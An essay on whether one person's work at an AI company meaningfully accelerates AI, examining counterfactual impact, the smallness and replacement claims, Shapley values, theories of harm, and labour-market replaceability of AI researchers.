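# Counterfactual impact and the argument that one person's acceleration of AI is negligible

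## The argument that one person cannot speed up AI enough to matter

A common argument in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is that one person's work cannot change the pace of the field enough to matter morally. People offer it to engineers, designers and researchers who think AI is moving too fast but want to work on it anyway. The argument depends on what philosophers call counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happens if a person acts minus the value of what would have happened otherwise. If that difference is close to zero, the reasoning goes, a person who worries about fast AI progress can contribute to it with a clear conscience.

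In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Andy Matuschak describes hearing this argument from an acquaintance. Matuschak is a crowdfunded researcher who designs experimental software interfaces. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, shocked him because it could outdo a well-educated teenager at many short mental tasks. He soon had a growing number of ideas for software built on such models, including a new kind of interface for reading. He was also worried about mass job loss, cyberattacks, concentrated power and accidents caused by systems that nobody understands. He was not an AI researcher and would not have felt comfortable working directly on making the models more capable. But now he had his own designs to build, and he thought that anyone who finds the current pace reckless should not add to it.

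When he explained this to people in San Francisco, most were bewildered. One told him, somewhat sheepishly, "you're just not that important!" This person thought AI was already moving so quickly that nobody would notice if he sped it up, and that a speculative reading interface seemed harmless.

Matuschak thought the argument "basically right, in terms of my direct counterfactual impact", but he expected his influence on younger designers, imitators and investors to matter more than his own software. He also distrusted the reasoning because it rests on utilitarianism, a moral theory that he thought often produces terrible conclusions. In response to the idea that he was one small drop in a big ocean, he asked what would happen if everybody acted on the same rule. He warned that motivated reasoning comes far too easily in this area because going faster brings so much money and status. He judged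 the reading interface acceptable for now, with many caveats, and promised to publish AI-based work only when he thought it likely to bring significant social benefit.

### Why the date matters

Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. If a system that can run a company's accounts unaided would have arrived in June, and someone's work makes it arrive in May, that person has accelerated AI by a month, even if the system is the same in every detail. A person can therefore object to acceleration without objecting to AI, as Matuschak did in working notes from the same spring, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023). He wrote that he wanted to see artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) in his lifetime, only more slowly, or more carefully: "It's a pace issue." The economist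 Robin Hanson takes the thought further in *AI is Acceleration*. He argues that most complaints about AI are complaints people would have about the future even without AI, except that AI might bring that future sooner.

People disagree about whether an earlier date is worse. Those who fear speed say that safety research, law and retraining all need time. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that models are improving faster than people's ability to control them, according to NDTV's September 2026 article *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Matuschak argues that an invention that spreads over a generation disrupts jobs far less than one that spreads overnight, because some workers retire before it reaches them and others have enough warning to choose a different career. Those who welcome speed think about people who are sick or poor today. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, promises a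 world without poverty or disease, and if AI can deliver even part of that, every month of delay harms people it could have helped. One person can hold both views, as NDTV also reports that Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

The argument about one person's work is meant for people who already think that faster AI progress is worse. It does not depend on whether they are right, and they can accept every step of it without changing their minds.

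### The argument in steps

Matuschak's acquaintance was reasoning as a utilitarian. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone it affects. It is a form of consequentialism, which judges conduct by its results. In *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves roughly states the simplest version of consequentialism as the view that a person has moral reason to do something to the extent that doing it tends to lead to the best consequences overall. For someone who thinks this way, Matuschak's worry becomes a question of how much worse things will go if he builds the interface.

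Because the results of work are uncertain, consequentialists usually reason with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an engineer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a trick that brings advanced AI forward by 30 days, and will otherwise change nothing. The engineer's expected acceleration is 30 days divided by 1,000, or about 43 minutes. Calculating the expected value also requires an estimate of how good or bad each minute of acceleration is, and people disagree about whether faster AI development is good.

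With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. An act counts against a person only so far as the outcome is worse than it would have been if they had not acted.
2. One person's work hardly changes the pace of AI. Either so many people set that pace that one person's work barely changes it (the smallness claim), or someone else will do the work if this person declines it (the replacement claim).
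3. So small a difference may be ignored.

Conclusion: the fact that the work speeds up AI gives this person no reason to refuse it.

Premise 1 is a strong moral claim. It rules out the view that a person should stay out of a harmful project simply because it is harmful, regardless of what would happen without them. It also implies that the work's effects on a person's character, or on the field's standing among their colleagues, matter only if they change outcomes.

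Premise 2 is an empirical claim, so evidence about hiring, how discoveries happen, and what determines how fast AI advances could in principle settle it.

Premise 3 returns to morality, and how much the argument needs it depends on which half of premise 2 a person relies on. If a replacement would do exactly the same work at exactly the same time, the difference is zero and premise 3 is unnecessary. But the engineer with the 43 minutes does make a difference, and if AI affects everyone alive, that difference is 43 minutes for each of them. Someone who defends the engineer because the difference is small therefore needs a further reason for treating it as zero.

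The argument removes only one reason to turn down the job, the concern that taking it would speed up AI enough to matter. A person could accept the whole argument and still decline because the employer is careless or because they have a better use for their time. The argument also doesn't show that speeding up AI is good.

That consideration matters to more people than programmers. Arden Koehler's 2023 review for 80,000 Hours, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, concluded that the vast majority of roles at companies training the most capable AI models probably contribute to acceleration, even those outside research and engineering. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do as much good as they can, holds that such a role may be the best option for some of its readers, but that some of the roles may be extremely harmful. It therefore matters a good deal to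 a recruiter or an accountant at one of these companies whether a small acceleration is significant.

The same premises apply to people who want AI to advance faster. If one engineer makes no difference to when cures arrive, an engineer who thinks faster AI will save lives cannot cite those lives as a reason to join an AI company. People also use the small size of one person's effect to argue against taking these jobs, as well as for it, because it limits the good that person could do from the inside. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses little confidence in the companies' plans for keeping smarter-than-human AI in line with human intentions, and says one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially.

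### Two claims that do not need each other

People often run the smallness claim and the replacement claim together, perhaps because both end in a shrug. They concern different facts. Let *c* be the number of days by which a person's work brings AI forward, compared with a world in which nobody does that work. Let *r* be the share of that contribution that other people would supply if this person stayed away. Then the acceleration that depends on the person's choice is

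*c* × (1 − *r*).

The smallness claim is that *c* is close to zero, and the replacement claim is that *r* is close to one. Either would make the product tiny, and neither implies the other.

Suppose a technician maintains an ageing set of machines and is the only person who understands their faults. Without the technician, a training run would finish ten minutes later, and nobody else would make up the time, so *c* is tiny and *r* is zero. At the other extreme, a research director produces a design that brings advanced AI forward by 180 days, but an equally able candidate wanted the post and would have produced the same design by the same date. Here *c* is enormous and *r* is one, so the director's choice to accept the post did not change the date. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between. If a person contributes ten days and a substitute would have supplied nine of them, one day depends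 on that person.

An objector therefore has to rebut the two defences separately. The technician never claimed to be replaceable, so proof that the research director had no equal does not weaken the technician's defence. The director can accept that some individuals move the date by months and still argue that the other candidate would have done the same.

In practice, people tend to choose the claim that suits their position. Matuschak's acquaintance argued that one person's effect is small, and so did one of the advisers in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on whether people who want to reduce the risks of AI should take jobs that advance it. This adviser thought that the skills a junior employee gains at an AI lab probably do more good than the employee's contribution to the technology does harm, and that this holds on a wide range of views, including those on which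 advancing the technology is pretty harmful. This argument is milder than the numbered one and doesn't need premise 3, because the adviser weighs the small harm against a probably larger benefit instead of ignoring it.

People whose contribution is plainly large more naturally argue that someone else would replace them. NDTV describes AI companies reasoning that if they slow down, someone else will get there anyway. The argument also works on people who are being pressed to do something they object to. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a guide for working mathematicians, calls "If you don't do it, someone else will" a psychologically very powerful argument because it makes the objection seem unimportant: a person with strong convictions might refuse, at some personal sacrifice, and then watch someone else do the work anyway.

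People often blur the two claims into a general feeling that AI is coming regardless. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, in The Free Press Journal, reported that Coxon ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they would stay quiet because progress feels inevitable or use the moment to push for different conditions. A researcher who feels that progress is inevitable may believe that one person contributes too little to matter, or that someone else would do the same work, and evidence for one of these beliefs is not evidence for the other.

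### The weapons scientist of 1975

Philosophers discussed this defence long before the AI industry existed. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but adds, truthfully, that if he does not do it someone else will. An AI researcher who wishes the whole field would slow down but takes a job in it anyway is in much the same position.

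Glover mentions people who defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in a similar way, and he points out that the same defence would cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do it. He thinks most of us would not take the defence very seriously in such cases. He also thinks it is very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who believes that moral decisions should rest mainly or wholly on the difference they make to the consequences. That belief is close to premise 1, and Glover himself defends it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of the paper, states the view plainly: "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong."

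Glover divides the excuse into two kinds, which correspond almost exactly to smallness and replacement. Some people say that what they do makes little difference, such as the couple who decide that one more child adds almost nothing to the world's overpopulation, or the person who thinks a gift to charity is too small to matter against world hunger. Others say that what they do makes no difference at all, such as the weapons scientist, or the citizen who doesn't vote because a single vote will not change the result. The citizen's case doesn't involve replacement, since nobody else casts that vote instead.

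## What counterfactual impact measures

Glover's weapons scientist is in effect claiming a counterfactual impact of zero. Written as a formula:

counterfactual impact = V(what happens if the person acts) − V(what would have happened if they had not)

V stands for value, measured in whatever unit suits the question, such as lives, dollars or days of acceleration. People can observe what happens when they act, but they can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. The calculated impact often depends more on that estimate than on anything they did.

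### Choosing a baseline

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes an action and what would happen otherwise, which is called the baseline. The baseline depends on what the person would do instead. Suppose an engineer's work at one AI company would bring advanced AI forward by ten days. If the engineer would otherwise teach physics, taking the job accelerates AI by ten days. If the engineer would otherwise join a rival and bring AI forward by eight days there, taking the job accelerates AI by two days.

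In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) writes the formula slightly differently, as the value of the world with a person minus its value without them. This version gives ten days in both cases because it removes the engineer entirely. It suits a historian better than a job applicant, who will still work somewhere if they don't take the job.

The baseline also has to include what other people would do. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, spends $1 million on handing out bed nets. If it had spent nothing, DFID, then Britain's aid department, would have spent $500,000 on the nets. Instead, DFID spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's spending therefore leads to $1 million worth of nets and $250,000 worth of other aid, compared with $500,000 worth of nets without it. The charity's impact is $750,000, a quarter less than it spent.

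Economists sometimes deliberately leave out part of the response to a worker's absence. Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* defines a worker's marginal product as output with the worker minus output without them, assuming that the employer rearranges everything else efficiently but does not hire a replacement. This can be large even for someone the employer could replace within a week. In *c* × (1 − *r*), *c* is also measured against a baseline without a replacement, and the factor (1 − *r*) then accounts for replacement.

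Estimates of counterfactual impact can change once the outcome is known, and a person deciding whether to take a job has to estimate beforehand. David Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, considers the three Western COVID-19 vaccines that regulators began to authorise in December 2020. In hindsight each one seems to have had little impact, because the other two would have been available without it. But nobody knew beforehand which would work. If three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and any two would continue without the third, each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Its expected impact is therefore an eighth of the value of having a vaccine, even if its impact later turns out to be zero.

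### Causes, averages and credit

A person can help to cause something and still have no counterfactual impact on it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, use the example of Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a window. Either rock would be enough to shatter it. If Suzy hadn't thrown hers, the window would still have broken, but it would be odd to deny that her throw was a cause. The example counts against the simple theory that one event causes another if and only if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Similarly, even if an engineer proves that a model would have come out on the same day without them, they may still have helped to produce it.

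A person's counterfactual impact can differ from their average share of a group's results. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* points out that the first doctors in a population do much more good than those who join later. When Greg, the doctor who wrote it, left clinical practice in the UK, the remaining doctors took over his most important work and dropped their own least important work. If ten doctors save 1,000 people and nine would have saved 980, the average is 100 but the tenth doctor's impact is 20. Dividing an AI company's progress by its headcount can similarly overstate one employee's impact. It can also understate it, since each member of a ten-person team may be indispensable.

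Credit and blame are also different from counterfactual impact. Behrle argues that people can deserve something because of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about them, and that in a complex economy the size of the difference a worker makes is mostly a fact about what other workers do together. Similarly, an engineer who fixes an obscure bug without knowing that a reckless project depends on the fix could have an enormous impact and deserve no blame.

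People often confuse credit with impact. The philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether a donor who pays for a Malawian boy's bed net deserves all the credit for saving him from malaria, when other people developed the nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, calls this a basic error: if the boy would have died without the donation, the donation made a difference of one life, however many other people were also necessary. A commenter replied that Wenar was asking how to divide credit fairly, while the post was about how to choose between actions. The commenter has a point, since the donor can make a difference of one life without deserving all the credit.

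### What the comparison is good for

Counterfactual impact is most useful when an action looks good but isn't. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a passer-by pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The patient regains consciousness but has permanent spinal damage, which the better-trained paramedics would have avoided. A real example is the American government programme Scared Straight. Crime rates fell among the children who took part, but they fell faster in a control group, so the programme increased crime overall.

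Counterfactual impact is sometimes zero. According to 80,000 Hours, total giving stays at a roughly constant share of GDP, so £1,000 raised by a charity fundraiser would most likely have gone to another charity eventually. If that charity is equally good, the fundraiser had no counterfactual impact, whatever good the money does. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest may also have no impact, unless the resignation changes somebody's mind or leaves a gap that the company can't fill.

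The comparison also reduces claims of impact that are partly true. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, used the example of a surgeon, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 people. But if the surgeon had not taken the job, another surgeon would probably have done the operations, so the true impact is smaller. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) calculated that a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week for 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, performs about 4,000 in total. If the surgeon retires at 47, colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 people.

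Todd came to think people were concluding too much from the example. It shows that the surgeon's impact is less than 100 lives, but not how much less. If the true figure is half, saving 50 lives still does a great deal of good, and halving the impact of a very harmful job still leaves a lot of harm. Todd admitted that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested a person's direct impact was typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

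The same subtraction applies to every option, so people can use it to compare jobs that otherwise have little in common. 80,000 Hours estimates that an assistant who saves a researcher a tenth of their time has about a tenth of the researcher's impact, even if the assistant makes no discoveries. An engineer could in principle use the same method to weigh a few hours of acceleration against a year of safety research.

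### Three laboratories and two founders

Difficulties arise when several people contribute to the same result. Suppose they cause 90 units of harm, counted here as a positive number to avoid minus signs.

Three laboratories are each ready to release a dangerous model. Any one release would cause 90 units of harm, and further releases would add nothing. All three go ahead. If any one of them had held back, the other two would still have caused 90 units, so each laboratory's counterfactual impact is 90 − 90 = 0. The three impacts add up to 0, although there would have been no harm without the laboratories.

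Suppose two founders start a company that does 90 units of harm. One has the money and the other has the technical skill, and neither could have started it alone or found another partner. If either founder had stayed out, the company would have done no harm, so each has a counterfactual impact of 90. Those figures add up to 180, twice the harm the company did.

Both calculations are correct. Each figure measures one contributor's impact with the others in the baseline, and the definition doesn't require these figures to add up to the total. A group's impact is the difference made by removing the whole group at once, which is 90 for the laboratories and 90 for the founders. The fact that no single laboratory made a difference doesn't mean that the laboratories together made none.

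### Dividing the harm

Some people would still like figures for individuals that add up. One way to get them is the Shapley value, which comes from the work of Lloyd Shapley in cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve by acting together. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time. Note how much each adds on arriving, then average that amount over every order in which they could have joined. For *n* contributors,

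Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

*P* is the set of contributors who joined before *i*, *v* is the harm a set would cause by itself, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders.

The three laboratories can join in six orders. The first to join adds 90, and the other two add 0. Each laboratory comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (2 × 90) ÷ 6 = 30. The two founders can join in two orders. The first to join adds 0, because one founder can't start the company alone, and the second adds 90. Each founder comes second once, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 90) ÷ 2 = 45.

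Sempere argues that Shapley values are a better guide than counterfactual impact when several people are involved. He gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each had a counterfactual impact of zero because the other would have invented it anyway, but Shapley values give each of them half the credit. He also imagines ten people who independently replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and make it freely available. If the first release does 10 million units of damage and the rest add nothing, each person has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of 1 million units.

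The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only formula that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, people in identical positions get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's shares in two separate steps add up to their share in both together.

Sempere also thinks that people who maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to donate. One project needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Two smaller projects need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would fail without either of them. If they fund one small project each, their individual counterfactual impact falls to 10, but the total good rises from 15 to 20. Their Shapley values are higher when they fund the small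 projects, at 10 each instead of 7.5.

But a person's share of responsibility does not measure what would change if they acted differently. If one of the three laboratories holds back, the harm stays at 90 units rather than falling by 30. If one founder walks away, the harm falls by 90, not 45. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project and cannot get it back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing that project or 10 by funding a small one. Her share would be 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for the small one, so if she goes by shares she will choose the small project and produce 5 fewer units.

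The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar objection to a cruder method, which divides a total equally among everyone who took part. Carter retells two of Parfit's cases in *Dilemmas*. In the first, you are one of four people who must stand on a platform to lift 100 trapped miners to safety. A fifth person is ready to take your place if you leave, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. Your equal share of the miners is at least 20 lives, so the method favours staying, but staying saves 100 people in total and leaving saves 110. In the second case, nobody can take your place, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is 25 lives, so the method favours leaving, which would save 50 people and let 100 die.

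Shapley values can handle the second case because, as Sempere points out, they account for what each person could do alone. Any group that includes you but lacks one of the others can save 50 people, and all four of you can save 100. If you join last you add 100, and if you join earlier you add 50, so your Shapley value for the rescue is (100 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 62.5. This is more than the 50 you would get by leaving, so maximizing your Shapley value correctly leads you to stay. Alice's problem can also be fixed. If Bob's decision is final, it can be treated as part of the circumstances, which leaves Alice as the only contributor and makes her Shapley value equal to her counterfactual impact. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Manheim quotes, recommends using Shapley values only when the other people's decisions are still "live".

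They can mislead even then. A commenter on Manheim's post imagines three groups that could attempt the same project. Success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. One attempt has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2, two attempts also have a total of 2, and three have a total of 1. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that each group's Shapley value is +1/3. If all three groups treat a positive share as a reason to go ahead, the third attempt lowers the expected total from 2 to 1. Grilo replied that a positive share only shows that an action is better than doing nothing, and that people should compare it with their other options. But even that claim is false for the third group if the other two are going ahead, because the total would stay at 2 if it did nothing.

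A contributor's Shapley value also depends on how the other contributors are counted. Sempere describes a government that vaccinates 30 per cent of a state's 10 million people and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 35 per cent. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate and equally necessary agencies. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations either way. To calculate their Shapley share of an AI company's harm, a programmer would first have to decide whether the company is one contributor or several thousand.

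Manheim originally called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases. He later conceded to a critic that it was the wrong tool, but complained that "just model counterfactuals better" leaves open how people should cooperate. Both points seem fair. Someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know what will change if they take it, which a Shapley value does not estimate. It is better suited to dividing credit or costs among people who have agreed to work together.

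### Harm with more causes than it needs

The three laboratories also raise a problem for a popular theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) states formally in *Harm*. It applies counterfactual impact to a single victim, so that an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if they would have been better off without it.

In *Plural harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg test the account on the example of two gunmen who independently shoot the same man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so he would have died even if one gunman had not fired. The account therefore implies that neither shooting harms him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than enough causes, so removing any one of them would not prevent it.

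In pre-emption, one cause acts before another that would have done the same or worse. If a gunman kills someone whom a second gunman would otherwise have killed a moment later, only the first is the killer, but his shot leaves the victim hardly worse off. Carlson and colleagues borrow another example from Hanna, in which Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher. Knight has been learning anger-management techniques, and without them he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the choking does not harm him.

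The replacement claim describes a kind of pre-emption, since an employee who takes a job keeps out a candidate who would have done the same work. With AI, the replacement would often have done the work later. If a second laboratory would have released the same model a month after the first, the first laboratory brought the harm forward by a month, and that month is part of its impact even on a purely counterfactual account.

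Parfit gave the best-known answer, which the philosopher Neil Feit has developed. Neither gunman harms the victim alone, but the two shootings harm him together, because he would have been better off if neither had happened. Without a limit, the group of events could include irrelevant ones, such as a blackbird singing nearby. The usual solution is to count only the smallest group of events whose absence would have left the victim better off. On this view, the three releases harm people together, although no single release does.

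Carlson and colleagues think the answer fails. They imagine two people who each inject a man with a harmless substance, and the two substances combine into a deadly poison. He would have lived if either injection had not been given, so each injection is a smallest group by itself. The rule therefore implies that each injection harms him but that the two do not harm him together, which seems backwards. The case of the two founders has the same structure.

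Feit's own version also counts combinations of harmful groups, but it has a problem with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured him, and both together cure him but give him mild heartburn. Each pill leaves him worse off than if he had taken only the other, so each is harmful, and therefore the pair is too. But he is much better off than if he had taken neither, so the pair also benefits him overall, which Carlson and colleagues regard as a contradiction.

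They have another objection, which applies to both versions. Suppose that the second gunman fires only after the victim is dead, but would have killed him if the first had not. The two shootings still form a harmful group, so an act can belong to such a group without harming anyone. A laboratory that released its model after a rival had done all the damage would be in the second gunman's position.

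Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes the problems with the counterfactual comparison to judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives that are relevant in a particular situation. Carlson and colleagues doubt that any purely counterfactual theory can work. They think that to harm someone is to affect their well-being for the worse, and that a person can do this even if the victim would otherwise have been just as badly off. If they are right, then complicity aside, an engineer could harm people by doing a job even while certain that refusing it would spare nobody.

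## Whether someone else would fill the job

Few engineers could be certain that refusing a job would prevent no harm, because that depends on who would take it instead. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) illustrates the replacement claim with Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone else. If it chose well, that person would be only slightly less good than Sophie and might save nine lives a week. By taking the job, Sophie would therefore save only one additional life a week. In the notation *c* × (1 − *r*), *c* is ten lives and *r* is 0.9.

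MacAskill concluded that Sophie could do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away, since whoever took the job instead would probably donate little. He used similar reasoning to defend some morally controversial careers, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. An AI engineer whose likely replacement is nearly as capable could make a similar argument.

But the example works only if exactly one person steps in and leaves nothing important undone elsewhere. MacAskill admitted in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex. When he estimated how much better it would be to donate, he also assumed that only half of the benefit from the charity job would happen anyway.

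### How many workers one refusal removes

When a candidate turns down a job, the employer has to hire someone who would otherwise be doing something else, and may have to offer more money. At the higher wage, some employers will hire fewer people. Some of the work the candidate would have done is therefore never done, and other people do the rest.

The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand for labour, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows in response to the same rise.

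Suppose that 10,000 people do a certain job, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, and another 300 people decide that they would like to do it. Competition for jobs pushes the wage down by 1 per cent. Employers respond by creating 100 jobs, and 200 of the original workers leave for other work. The 300 newcomers have added 100 jobs, or a third of a job each. In general, one more willing worker raises total employment by

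*d* / (*d* + *s*).

The same calculation applies to someone who declines the job. If *d* = 1 and *s* = 2, total employment falls by a third of a worker, because the slightly higher wage attracts other people who supply the remaining two-thirds. The blogger Ben Kuhn uses the same fraction in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* to argue that people exaggerate how replaceable they are.

The figure of a third of a worker is an average over many decisions. Most refusals will change nobody's plans, but occasionally one will lead an employer to leave a post empty. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives the example of a newcomer who lowers the wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is an even chance that some employer hires one more person at the lower wage, the newcomer adds half a job in expectation.

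The fraction varies widely between jobs. The same article tentatively puts it below a half in banking and consultancy, because people with transferable skills can easily move to other work. It is probably above a half in charity work, because people who badly want to work for a charity don't leave when pay falls slightly. This is a problem for the example of Sophie. The fraction is close to zero for British barristers, since the number of training places is more or less fixed, and close to one for very specialised posts that employers struggle to fill.

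These are educated guesses, because economists have good estimates for very few occupations, and even those can differ widely. The article cites two studies of how readily nurses move to a particular hospital when it pays more. One estimated the elasticity of supply at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If the hospital's *d* were 1, a nurse who turned down a job there would reduce its staff by anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of a nurse. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd guessed that the average across jobs was about a half, which his interviewer said sounded "suspiciously convenient".

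Demand for AI researchers may be unusually inelastic. St John (2025), in *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs*, puts *d* at about 1 for most types of labour but much lower for airline pilots, partly because their salaries are a small share of an airline's costs. AI researchers' salaries are also small compared with the cost of the chips they use. Suppose *d* is 0.5 for them. If plenty of people could do the work and *s* is 2, a refusal removes only a fifth of a worker, because the company pays whatever it takes to attract somebody else. If hardly anyone else could do it and *s* is 0.1, a refusal removes five-sixths of a worker. So the replacement claim depends heavily on how many other people could do the job, and how soon.

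### Worse replacements and gaps elsewhere

These fractions apply only if all workers are equally good. Sophie's replacement is not quite as good as she is, so the calculation needs both corrections. With *d* = 1 and *s* = 2, other people would supply two-thirds of a worker without her. A full worker would save nine lives a week, so they would save six. Sophie would save ten, so she makes a difference of four lives a week instead of one.

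The comparison of nine lives with ten is also only a guess. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin used a spreadsheet to estimate how much an employer loses when its best applicant turns down the job. If ability varies like height, with nobody far above the rest, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and soon levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it varies more like income, with a few people far ahead, the gap can grow, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. A large number of applicants therefore doesn't prove that the best one is replaceable. Wiblin was very unsure which pattern fits real jobs, though he suspected that the best people in difficult, creative work such as academic research differ widely in ability.

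The loss is different for a company that hires many people at once. In the income-like version of Wiblin's model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. If a company wants ten people and the tenth best declines, it loses very little by hiring the eleventh. If the best applicant declines, the company still hires the eleventh, but it loses the full difference between the best and the eleventh.

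Employers can't rank people perfectly either. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of recruitment in which high-paying firms with skilled recruiters hire every applicant they want and still make some bad hires. When Wiblin added errors of judgement to his spreadsheet, the advantage of the apparent best candidate shrank.

The effect of refusing a job also depends on where the replacement comes from. Suppose an engineer who would bring AI forward by ten days turns the job down, and the company hires someone who will bring it forward by nine days but was contributing six at a rival. If the rival can't fill the empty post, the refusal delays AI by seven days (10 − 9 + 6). If the replacement comes from a bank, the refusal delays AI by one day and the bank loses a programmer. A replacement who would otherwise have worked on AI safety is more worrying, because the refusal then also reduces safety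 research.

In practice, the rival would also look for a replacement, and so would the replacement's old employer. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this chain the "Iteration Effect" and used it to criticise the simple comparison between a worker and the next candidate. An engineer who considers only who came second in the hiring round leaves out the rest of the chain.

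### Why 80,000 Hours played the argument down

By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability, which it had done a lot to popularise. Todd saw people misusing the argument. Some used it to excuse harmful jobs, while others turned away from useful jobs at charities because they assumed somebody else would do them just as well.

Todd gave three reasons for thinking that people are often less replaceable than this. An employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one, and organisations often complain that hiring is very hard. And the person who would have taken the job is free to do something else, with effects that are hard to trace. He apologised on behalf of the organisation, partly because its earlier statements may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including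 80,000 Hours itself. He also suggested that candidates test their replaceability by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

None of this shows that people are usually hard to replace. To find out, a person has to look into the particular job.

80,000 Hours returned to the argument in its review of frontier AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024. It had heard people say that an employee who does slightly harmful work makes no real difference because so many other applicants want the job. It replied that hiring is imperfect, but an offer is still a reason to believe you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It added that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so one more willing person means more work gets done.

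An offer is weak evidence, though, that the person hired is much better than the next candidate. It shows that the company preferred one to the other, but the gap could be tiny for the last few people hired in a big intake. A shortage of talent would matter more, because a company that can't find enough good people may have no next candidate.

### How scarce AI talent is

Plenty of evidence points to a shortage of AI talent in 2025 and 2026, although much of it comes from recruiters, who have an interest in reporting one. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* cites a technology executive who has seen roles take four to six months or more to fill, up from two to three. If a post stays empty for five months, and the person who declined it would have stayed for two years, about a fifth of the work goes undone even if the eventual replacement is just as good.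 Five months may overstate the delay at the most famous AI companies, which poach staff from other employers.

A recruiter told TechTarget that the best candidates don't submit applications, and that top companies go directly to the people they want. A company could therefore have thousands of applicants for a post and still be unable to replace the person it approached.

Replacing people is costly in other industries too, because a newcomer can't simply pick up where the last person left off. The economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied what happens to firms when a worker dies, and Lazarus, who designed a model for that research, reports that the findings point to such costs.

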